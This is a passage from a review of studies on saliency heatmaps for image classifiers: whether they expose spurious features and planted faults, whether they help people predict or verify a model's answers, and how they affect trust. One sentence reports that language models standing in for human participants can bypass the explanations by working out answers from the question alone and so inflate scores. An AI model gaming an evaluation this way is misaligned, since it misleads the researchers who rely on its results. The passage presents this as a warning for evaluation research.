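| 10% of the training labels were wrong | Maps for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when its label was correct |
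| Random numbers replaced trained weights | Guided backpropagation and similar methods barely changed |
| The model received a kind of picture it was not trained on | Maps could look similar to those from a suitable model |

Only the first fault showed clearly in the maps. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sold a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

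Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. The background fault is therefore the most relevant case in practice, since a model with a working shortcut makes few mistakes that people could notice.

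### When nobody suspects the fault

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a tester, unlike the researchers in the study with backgrounds, doesn't know where to look. Their training images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, or photographs of dogs, and in one class they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature switched more than 85% of other images to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

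The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays as structural similarity scores, where 1 means that two maps are identical.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tag present: match with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tag present: match with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
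| No tag present: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when the faulty model used it. But the second row is not much lower, so a tester could easily wrongly conclude that a normal model uses the tag. This agrees with the watermark experiment.

The third row represents a tester who has only X-rays without the tag. With guided backpropagation, the faulty model's maps looked much like the normal model's. The other methods produced maps that differed more, but a tester usually has only one model and can't compare them. Even if the maps look odd, they don't show that a tag is the reason. For the blurred background, every method did poorly even on images that contained the blur.

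The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and warned some of them about possible spurious features. Without explanations, the faulty model got a median rating of 4 with or without the warning. With SmoothGrad maps it got 3 in both cases, while a normal model got 4. The heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty model, but they still rated it in the middle of the scale. Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group had received the warning and results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept affects the predictions.

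*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may still be effective at detecting unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare how well different types do so. A small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* also gave a more favourable result. A classifier trained on pictures with a marker in a 5×5-pixel corner correctly classified 98% of marked test pictures but only 63% of unmarked ones.

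| Highest attribution fell in the marker's corner | Marked pictures | Unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 96% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 100% | 92% |

Grad-CAM usually highlighted the corner even when it was empty, which makes sense if the model had learned to treat an empty corner as evidence too. But Grad-CAM didn't reveal the cause of an error in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), where a network learned to recognise sheep by a red square, then labelled a sheep without the square as a cow. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images, which showed sheep with red squares.

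In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of object. For example, a smiley-face patch made it label almost any picture "bullfrog". They ran 16 attribution methods on pictures containing such patches and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position. Most methods did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all.

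That was an easy version of the task, because a real tester may have no picture containing the patch. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that don't need one. These methods generate new images designed to trigger a chosen answer, and the study measured how well they helped people identify the planted features. They did better overall but still missed many faults.

### Fair and biased face recognition

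Some faults are not tied to any part of an image. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained one face-recognition model on balanced artificial data and two on biased data. The biased data showed faces of one skin tone only from the front, light-skinned faces for one model and dark-skinned faces for the other. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons between relevance-propagation maps from different models.

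| Fair model compared with | Chose the fair model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model with only frontal views of dark-skinned faces | 52.8% | 0.36 |
| Model with only frontal views of light-skinned faces | 41.9% | 0.005 |

The first result is consistent with guessing. In the second comparison, people chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence didn't reliably indicate which model was fair either.

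The p-values come from a binomial test, which treats all the choices as independent. But each person made many choices, so the evidence that the maps misled people is probably weaker than the p-value of 0.005 suggests. Still, there is no sign that the maps helped. This is unsurprising, because the bias was a lack of side views of one group in the training data, and a heatmap can't show that by highlighting part of a face.

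### What the successful cases have in common

The horse tag, the letters on X-rays and the snow behind the wolves in the LIME experiment each occupied a separate, visible part of the picture, whereas blur, wrong labels and the type of scanner don't. Adebayo and colleagues mention scanner type as a shortcut that an earlier model used to detect hip fractures. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested attribution methods more strictly by partly randomising the original labels, so that a model had to use a planted feature to do well. The methods were ineffective when the planted feature wasn't visible.

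Heatmaps are also more helpful when testers already suspect a particular feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise testers to make heatmaps of inputs that contain the suspected feature, for the class it is thought to favour. Nobody suspected the horse tag in advance, but anyone who saw the highlighted corner could tell that a line of text has nothing to do with horses. A less familiar feature, such as an unusual texture in an X-ray, might not be as obvious.

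Looking at many heatmaps can reveal a pattern that a few would miss, as with the aeroplanes. *FaceX* (2024) likewise notes that a single map can show a biased decision by a face classifier but isn't enough to support a general statement about the model. However, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that SpRAy, which sorts many maps into groups, didn't reliably identify spurious features, especially when they appeared together with the object itself.

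### Why a heatmap on the right object doesn't clear the model

A heatmap that highlights the wrong object can expose a fault, but one that highlights the right object doesn't rule out a fault. Yet *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* shows Grad-CAM maps that highlight the lungs in four COVID-19 X-rays, and concludes that "we can be confident" that the model relies on the regions with information about the disease.

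But a heatmap shows a location, and many properties can share that location. Suppose a photograph has two regions, the animal and the background, and every tiger in the training data is orange with stripes. One model gives a score of 1 if the animal has stripes, and another gives 1 if it is orange. Both give 0 for a plain grey baseline.

| Model | Attribution of the animal | Attribution of the background | Score for an orange tiger | Score for a white tiger |
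|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses stripes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two models' heatmaps for the orange tiger are identical and perfectly faithful, but only one of the models recognises a white tiger. Computing attributions for smaller regions might separate the stripes from the fur between them, but each pixel of a stripe would still have a single attribution for its colour, its brightness and its part in the pattern.

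*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise blond hair on data with few blond men, so it can use gender as a clue. A heatmap that highlights the head would be consistent with the model using either hair colour or gender.

A lung X-ray contains similar clues. DeGrave told the Allen School that a model might judge a patient to be elderly and predict COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex from chest X-rays, and *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* notes that they can detect race in several kinds of medical image. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so testing a model on outside data might not reveal that it relies on sex.

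A bright patch over the lungs in a coarse heatmap could include medical equipment lying on top of them. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted relevant parts of the chest, but finer gradient maps also picked out breathing tubes, monitor wires and written annotations.

Giving each property of a picture its own attribution doesn't necessarily reveal whether a model relies on it. Clark and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time varying the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In one version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. Networks trained on these scored 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue. The researchers described each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation, so that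 lightness had its own attributions. Four of the five methods gave lightness more attribution in bright pictures than in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use it as a clue.

A more direct test changes the property but not its location, for instance by recolouring the tiger. Another uses test data in which the property is no longer correlated with the label, as with the equal numbers of men and women among the doctors and nurses. A third covers the object that the model should be using. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which some COVID-19 models did just as well with the lungs covered, so those models can't have needed the disease's visible effects on the lungs.

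## Do heatmaps help people judge what an image classifier will get right?

Most people who use a classifier need to know whether its answer is right, but they can't test a suspicion by editing the picture, as a developer can. Researchers measure whether heatmaps help by giving people tasks with known answers and comparing how many they get right with and without heatmaps.

Müller collected 68 such studies from 52 publications, which appeared between 2016 and early 2024. Forty-seven of them compared heatmaps with no explanation.

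| Effect of heatmaps on performance | Studies that reported it (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 |
| No effect | 33 |
| Cost | 14 |

The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and no effect or a harmful effect in another. They don't show how large the effects were. Müller included studies regardless of quality, and only 53% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis.

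### Judging the AI and judging the picture

Much of the variation came from the task. Heatmaps helped more often when people judged the AI, for instance by predicting its answer or deciding whether it had a bias, than when they judged the picture, such as by naming a bird with the AI's help. The gains also appeared in opposite circumstances.

| Task | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
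|---|---|---|
| Judging the AI | Often helped | Usually no help, sometimes harm |
| Judging the picture | No help, sometimes harm | Sometimes helped |

People tend to assume that a picture they find easy is also easy for the AI. A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of the picture can make them doubt this, which helps only if the AI is wrong. A heatmap can also help someone name a bird by pointing to the marking that identifies it, but if the AI hasn't found that marking, the heatmap may draw their attention to the wrong place.

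Users don't know in advance whether the AI is right, so they can't look at heatmaps only when heatmaps help. Suppose heatmaps improve people's judgements of the AI by 10 percentage points when it is wrong and worsen them by 2 points when it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the average effect is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points.

The two kinds of task overlap. Someone deciding whether to accept the label "lorikeet" is judging both the AI and the bird, and Müller acknowledges that tasks with the same structure sometimes ended up in different categories.

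Heatmaps helped people judge pictures most consistently when used as teaching material. People who received heatmaps as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test. In a study of chess players, one kind of heatmap improved their choice of moves, but two others, which highlighted too many or too few squares, made it worse.

### Predicting a network's answers

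If people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict its answers, an ability that researchers call simulatability. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people with a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. They earned an extra 50 pence for each correct prediction.

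Participants saw each photograph alongside 12 similar ones from the training data, including some that the network had got wrong. Half the participants also saw relevance-propagation maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph itself, so participants had to apply what they learned from the examples to a new picture.

Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), an improvement of less than one photograph in 14. Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

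Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right about only 6 of the 14 photographs. Across both groups, with and without maps, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its correct answers, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses. Someone who expected a mistake every time would have scored 57.1%, almost as much as the group with maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of error, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly detected nothing.

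The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, an average of 83.9% of the items were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, if they had seen maps, and 54.6% if they hadn't. People without maps mentioned the background and colours more often. Paying attention to the highlighted parts evidently did little to help participants predict the network's next answer.

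Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated this kind of test in three settings and analysed data from about 240 people in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. While studying, some groups saw heatmaps, one saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without the classifier. The control was included in case any map made people pay more attention.

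The first setting was a version of the husky and wolf task from the LIME paper, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. Half of the classifier's answers about huskies, wolves and foxes were wrong, so recognising the animals didn't help people predict its answers. The table gives the average percentage of people's predictions that were correct over the three rounds.

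| Maps seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

For huskies and wolves, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no map, a control group that the original husky experiment lacked. The gain with Grad-CAM was large, at 21 points. For leaves, gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly improved results. Plain gradients were therefore among the best methods for leaves, even though they were among the worst for exposing the background bias. No method helped with foxes.

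### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Predicting an answer isn't quite what a typical user has to do, since the user can already see the answer and has to decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 people without special expertise. About half judged labels for everyday objects and animals from the ImageNet collection, and the rest judged labels for dog breeds. Everyone saw the picture, the classifier's label and its confidence score. Most groups also saw one of these aids:

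- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of a picture that best preserves the class score
- a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier
- three training pictures with the predicted label that the classifier treated as most similar

A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by making almost invisible changes to the pictures.

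| Shown with the label | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, no heatmap method helped people significantly more than the others, and seeing similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or similar pictures than with the confidence score alone. Two-thirds of the dog-breed labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group of participants on that task.

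Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on real pictures, where the classifier is wrong less than two-thirds of the time, by leaving out the altered pictures and weighting the rest by how often each type occurs. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted a label whenever the confidence score was above a threshold was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the score were right 84.8% of the time. Heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. Maps from the prominent-object program, which contain no information about the classifier, also beat the rule by about 6 to 8 points, so the benefit of heatmaps may not come from what they show about the classifier. The prominent-object maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object, or by making people more cautious, since the group that saw them rejected more labels than the others.

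With dog breeds, people shown heatmaps did worse than the rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. People shown similar pictures instead did slightly better than the rule, at 82.9%. Most people know what a cauldron looks like but can't identify 120 breeds of dog, so they have little knowledge of their own to help them judge the classifier's answers about dogs.

The researchers compare heatmaps with similar training pictures using a photo of a bee-eater, a bird that the classifier labelled "lorikeet". The heatmap marked the bird, as it would have done for a correct label. The training pictures showed lorikeets with blue and orange markings that the bee-eater didn't have, so a person could see the mistake. In a smaller study of machine-learning researchers, people who saw similar pictures also did better. The six who saw them made the correct decision 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0%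 for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and none of them worked without an explanation.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) removed the class names so that people had to rely on the explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, some of them on explanations other than heatmaps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM heatmap and judged whether the prediction was right. For bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were right, participants would judge 52.6% of them correctly, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

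In a second task, participants saw four candidate classes for the same picture, each with its own map. They chose the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the model had predicted. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy on both questions.

| Grad-CAM maps | Found the right class | Found the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
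| ImageNet, model right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, model wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

Grad-CAM maps therefore contained some usable information, but they did little to help people find the right class when the model had missed it. Kim and colleagues had no group without explanations, because without class names that group would have had no information to base its answers on. Their results show how well people do with heatmaps alone, but not whether adding a heatmap to a named prediction improves decisions.

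### Estimating accuracy from three kinds of map

A user might also want to know how often a classifier is right about a particular kind of object. In 2025, Kares and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME help people judge this. They analyzed results from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. About half had never used saliency maps, and everyone had to pass a comprehension test first.

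The test used a standard ResNet-50 classifier and 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of images in that class the classifier would label correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
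| Photographs misjudged | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either other method. On the individual photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not than guided backpropagation. Before the study, the researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best. Participants' stated trust in the classifier didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it didn't indicate which maps were more useful.

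The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them helped. Even an error of 18 points could be worse than a reasonable guess. If four classes had true accuracies of 50%, 70%, 80% and 100%, someone who answered 75% each time would be off by 15 points on average without looking at a heatmap. Similarly, someone who assumed that the network was always right would misjudge only the photographs it got wrong, while a coin toss would misjudge half of them all.

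Grad-CAM's advantage may also come partly from how the maps were displayed. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, whereas the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent from the guided-backpropagation maps. All three groups saw the original photograph directly above the map, but the LIME and guided-backpropagation groups had to match the two by eye.

### Where the model looked, and what it found there

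Colin and colleagues tried to explain why heatmaps helped with wolves and leaves but not with foxes. They found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and the fox regions looked very alike. The fox maps weren't clearly less faithful, and they weren't more complicated, judging by how much a computer could compress them.

As with the striped and orange tigers, the maps showed which part of the image the model relied on, but not which feature of that part mattered. Location is enough in the wolf example, because a person who sees that the bright area is snow can guess the rule and apply it to the next picture. But a map might highlight the ears in both classes of fox without showing whether their length, shape or fur colour counts towards "kit fox".

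This explanation fits the results, but it is based on three settings that also differed in the classifier and the difficulty of the task. The leaves are also a partial exception. The two families look alike to a beginner, yet maps helped, perhaps by drawing attention to small details, such as veins, that people would otherwise have missed.

Other experiments fit the same pattern. Müller describes one in which people estimated ages from photographs of faces, and heatmaps made no difference. People already know to look at the wrinkles, and the hard part is estimating an age from them. Distorting the heatmaps made no difference either, as one would expect if people didn't need to be shown where to look.

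Even when a heatmap highlights an informative place, it leaves open how the network will classify a new picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a horse's legs may appear at another angle or size, and that a map of one picture doesn't show how far the score would fall without them. Their absence might matter a great deal if the head is also hidden, but little otherwise. When the network misses an object completely, its map for that object is often almost blank, so a person can see that the network found little evidence but not what it failed to recognise.

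People did better when the heatmap came with information about what the model had detected, such as similar example images or scores for named concepts. This was true in all the studies Müller found on the question, but researchers often design such studies to show the advantages of a new method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Why the best-scoring maps don't help people most

Developers usually compare heatmap methods with automatic metrics because those are cheaper than experiments with people. In the study by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven metrics, including the deletion test and the share of the map inside the object's bounding box, while Grad-CAM scored best on two and LIME on one. Yet people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM.

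The relationship was no clearer within each kind of map. The researchers tested whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a statistically significant relationship, but better scores went with better estimates in only five of these and with worse estimates in the other seven. Some of these relationships may reflect quirks of a few classes, because there were only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes.

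Earlier experiments found mostly weak relationships between measures of heatmap quality and people's accuracy or confidence. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a heatmap matched the object's location. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. Kim and colleagues found correlations near zero between such measures and people's confidence in a prediction. Colin and colleagues found that the methods that did best on the deletion test were among the least useful to people.

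The foxes show how this can happen. Suppose a classifier uses the ears and the heatmap always highlights them. The map does well on the deletion test because deleting the ears changes the score sharply, and it does well on measures of location because the ears are part of the fox. But if the map looks the same for both species, and for right and wrong answers, a person can't use it to predict the classifier's answer or spot a mistake.

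People may also fail to read information that the map contains. Kim and colleagues tested BagNet, a classifier that builds a heatmap for each class, adds up the values and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps are faithful by design, and a person can find its prediction among four maps by picking the one with the most red. For birds, participants identified the prediction 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading candidates looked too similar for people to compare their totals by eye.

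A computer can also read heatmaps, so it is possible to test whether they contain information about errors that people miss. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) did this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* for two networks, using 303,768 decisions per network from three hospital datasets. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated in the relevant part of the chest and added this number to an error detector based on the network's confidence. This never raised the detector's score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of the networks, more concentrated maps were associated with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another, so a rule learned at the first made the detector worse at the second. A different summary of the heatmaps might do better, but this one is close to what a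 person checks when judging whether the bright area is in the right place.

*Keeping Parts Honest*, a 2026 paper on explaining vision transformers through parts of an image, reports separately how often participants in its bird study chose the class that the model predicted and how often they chose the true class. The distinction matters because someone who knows birds well can name the species correctly and still fail to foresee the model's mistake. With the paper's own method, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when their answers were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong.

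Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants to make such tests cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can bypass the explanations by working out the tested model's answer from the question alone. They would then score highly even if the explanations were useless, so a high score wouldn't show that the explanations would help a person.

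## Do heatmaps raise trust, and is the added trust warranted?

A heatmap can change how much people trust a classifier without helping them judge it better. Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it or by recording how often they follow the classifier's advice, but the average of either measure doesn't show whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones.

Suppose a classifier is right about seven pictures out of ten, and three users rate their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100.

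| | Trust in each of the 7 right predictions | Trust in each of the 3 wrong predictions | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| User B | 85 | 35 | 70 |
| User C | 61 | 91 | 70 |

All three users have an average trust of 70, which matches the classifier's accuracy of 70%. But user A trusts every prediction equally and user C trusts the wrong ones more, so only user B's ratings help in deciding which predictions to accept.

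### What people say about their trust

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies of explanations. Only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or with randomly generated ones found that explanations increased trust. The review covers many kinds of explanation. Among the studies of feature-based explanations, which include heatmaps, it lists three in which trust rose, four with no significant change and one in which trust fell. Another found slightly more appropriate trust. This count ignores the size of each study, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

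In an experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, highlighting the important words in a text reduced people's trust and satisfaction. The effect can also depend on the setting. Colley and colleagues found that explanations raised trust in a self-driving car in a simulation, but not when people watched footage of real roads.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate in the abstract, but explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2² = 0.04). The results also varied widely between studies. The average combines heatmaps with other kinds of explanation, and it doesn't measure whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

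Trust ratings may partly reflect a feeling of understanding. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, explanations generally make people feel they understand a model better, but tests of their actual understanding give mixed results. Chromik and colleagues found that people became less sure of their understanding once they had to apply it. Researchers who ask about trust before people have applied their understanding may be measuring confidence that wouldn't last.

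### Heatmaps that people can and can't interpret

Whether a heatmap raises trust seems to depend on whether people can make sense of it. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) analysed results from 209 people who each judged 50 pictures with an AI's help. Some judged from pictures of bodies whether a person was obese, while others had the harder task of judging from faces whether a person was drowsy. Only some participants saw Grad-CAM maps.

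For each task, the researchers trained one network to produce maps that were easy to interpret and another to produce maps that were hard to interpret. In an earlier experiment, 129 other people rated from 1 to 5 how well the maps helped them interpret the AI's decisions. In the main experiment, participants rated the AI after every ten pictures, for instance on how reliable and competent it seemed and how comfortable it made them feel.

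In one version of the drowsiness task, participants saw the AI's answer and then accepted or rejected it. In the statistical analysis, showing a heatmap lowered their trust, while a higher interpretability rating raised it. Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that "just displaying the heatmaps" reduces trust in a difficult task.

That conclusion is stronger than the analysis supports, because anyone who saw a heatmap was subject to both effects at once. Suppose showing a heatmap lowers trust by 3 points and each point of interpretability raises it by 1. A heatmap rated 2 would then lower trust by 1 point, and one rated 4 would raise it by 1. Trust would fall by the full 3 points only if the heatmap were rated 0, which is impossible because the scale starts at 1. The experiment is better evidence that people trust an AI more with a clear heatmap than with a confusing one.

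It is doubtful that the added trust was warranted. In both tasks of the earlier experiment, people judged the pictures more accurately than the AI, with either kind of heatmap. So someone who generally deferred to the AI because its heatmaps were clear would probably have done worse than by deciding alone.

Trust ratings also don't reliably show which heatmaps are useful. Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between three kinds of heatmap, even though people estimated the classifier's accuracy best with one of them.

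### When people say one thing and do another

People who say they trust an AI don't always follow its advice. In the drowsiness task, participants who rated the AI as more reliable and competent followed it less. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that these participants may have wanted to teach the AI, because the researchers had told everyone that it would learn from their answers.

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large gap, in an experiment with 360 people. Participants judged whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous from a table of their properties. During training they saw five mushrooms, each with a SHAP chart and the model's predicted probability. Half the participants could also change a mushroom's properties and see how the chart and the probability changed.

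They then judged 20 new mushrooms without seeing any charts or predictions. They could answer "edible" or "poisonous" themselves or leave the decision to the model. Participants gained 15 points for each right answer, and for each wrong one some lost 10 points and others lost 25. This is a stricter test of trust than agreeing with an answer on the screen, because participants who left the decision to the model had to accept its answer before seeing it.

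They left only 35% of the decisions to the model, although almost 89% of them knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms. They were wrong in 44.8% of the decisions they made themselves, while the model was wrong in 19.7% of those they gave it. At those error rates, the average result per mushroom would be:

| | Wrong answer costs 10 points | Wrong answer costs 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | +3.8 | −2.9 |
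| Leaving it to the model | +10.1 | +7.1 |

Participants could have earned much more by relying on the model more often. Yet by the end, most said they tended to trust it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues attribute this trust to the model's low error rate during the test. Neither the size of the penalty nor the interactive charts significantly changed how often people used the model.

The experiment shows that questionnaire answers can poorly predict how people will act. It doesn't show how the SHAP charts affected trust, because every participant saw them in training. Without the charts, people might have relied on the model even less, or just as much.

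A small eye-tracking study provides tentative evidence of how heatmaps might change behaviour. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, a 2025 workshop presentation by Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues, describes ten people who each made 20 maintenance decisions for a textile-fibre factory. Some saw the model's output and input data, and others also saw a saliency map.

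The people with saliency maps trusted the model more and spent less time looking at the input data. Their decisions were also slightly closer to those of experts. They may have spent less time on the data because they stopped checking the model's work, or because they used the map to find the relevant part quickly. Looking at an extra picture also takes some attention away from the rest of the screen. With only ten people, all these differences could be due to chance.

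### Following right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated why this might happen. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received advice from a model, and 102 also saw SHAP explanations. Each person judged 12 cars and never learned which answers were right.

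The researchers counted how often people changed their minds after seeing the advice:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful |

Matschak and colleagues found that people given SHAP explanations considered the model more transparent. People who considered it more transparent were less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. But they also thought the model more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more of these harmful changes. These beliefs could therefore offset part of the benefit of perceived transparency. The researchers found no comparable effects on changes from wrong answers to right ones.

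The researchers randomized the explanations but not people's beliefs about the model. Someone who already admired AI might have rated the model as competent and also followed its bad advice, even if the belief in its competence didn't cause them to follow it. The errors were also unusually easy to notice. The model was right about 98% of the cars in its test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes. Explanations might be less helpful against the subtler mistakes of an accurate model.

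Even when a model is simple enough to show directly, seeing how it works may not help people catch its errors. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 people in five groups. Participants who could see how a simple model worked understood it better, but they were worse at noticing when its predictions were wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

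One way to reduce overreliance is to have people answer before they see the model's answer. According to Ventura and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that measures of this kind reduced overreliance and could improve how well people and AI performed together, even when explanations were available. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues add that people overrelied on the AI significantly less often than when they received only explanations.

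This makes sense because people who have already chosen an answer can see when the model disagrees with them, which gives them a reason to look at the case again. Someone who sees the advice first may never form an independent opinion. But deciding first doesn't remove the risk. Participants in the used-car experiment also made a first judgement, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Deciding first could also make people stick to their own mistakes, so an experiment should count both helpful and harmful changes of answer.

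### Picking mushrooms with an app

The most encouraging results come from three experiments by psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University Linz, described in *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*. Participants imagined picking mushrooms for a stew with an app called Forestly. They saw a photograph of a mushroom and the app's predictions, then decided whether it was edible and whether they would pick it. The researchers invented the app, but the predictions came from a real image classifier, which was sometimes wrong.

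Every participant saw a ranked list of possible species, with the probability of each and whether it was edible. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map and, for each predicted species, the picture in the collection that the classifier treated as most similar. In the first experiment, with 410 people, those who saw these explanations made significantly more correct decisions. A general introduction to how the AI worked had no significant effect.

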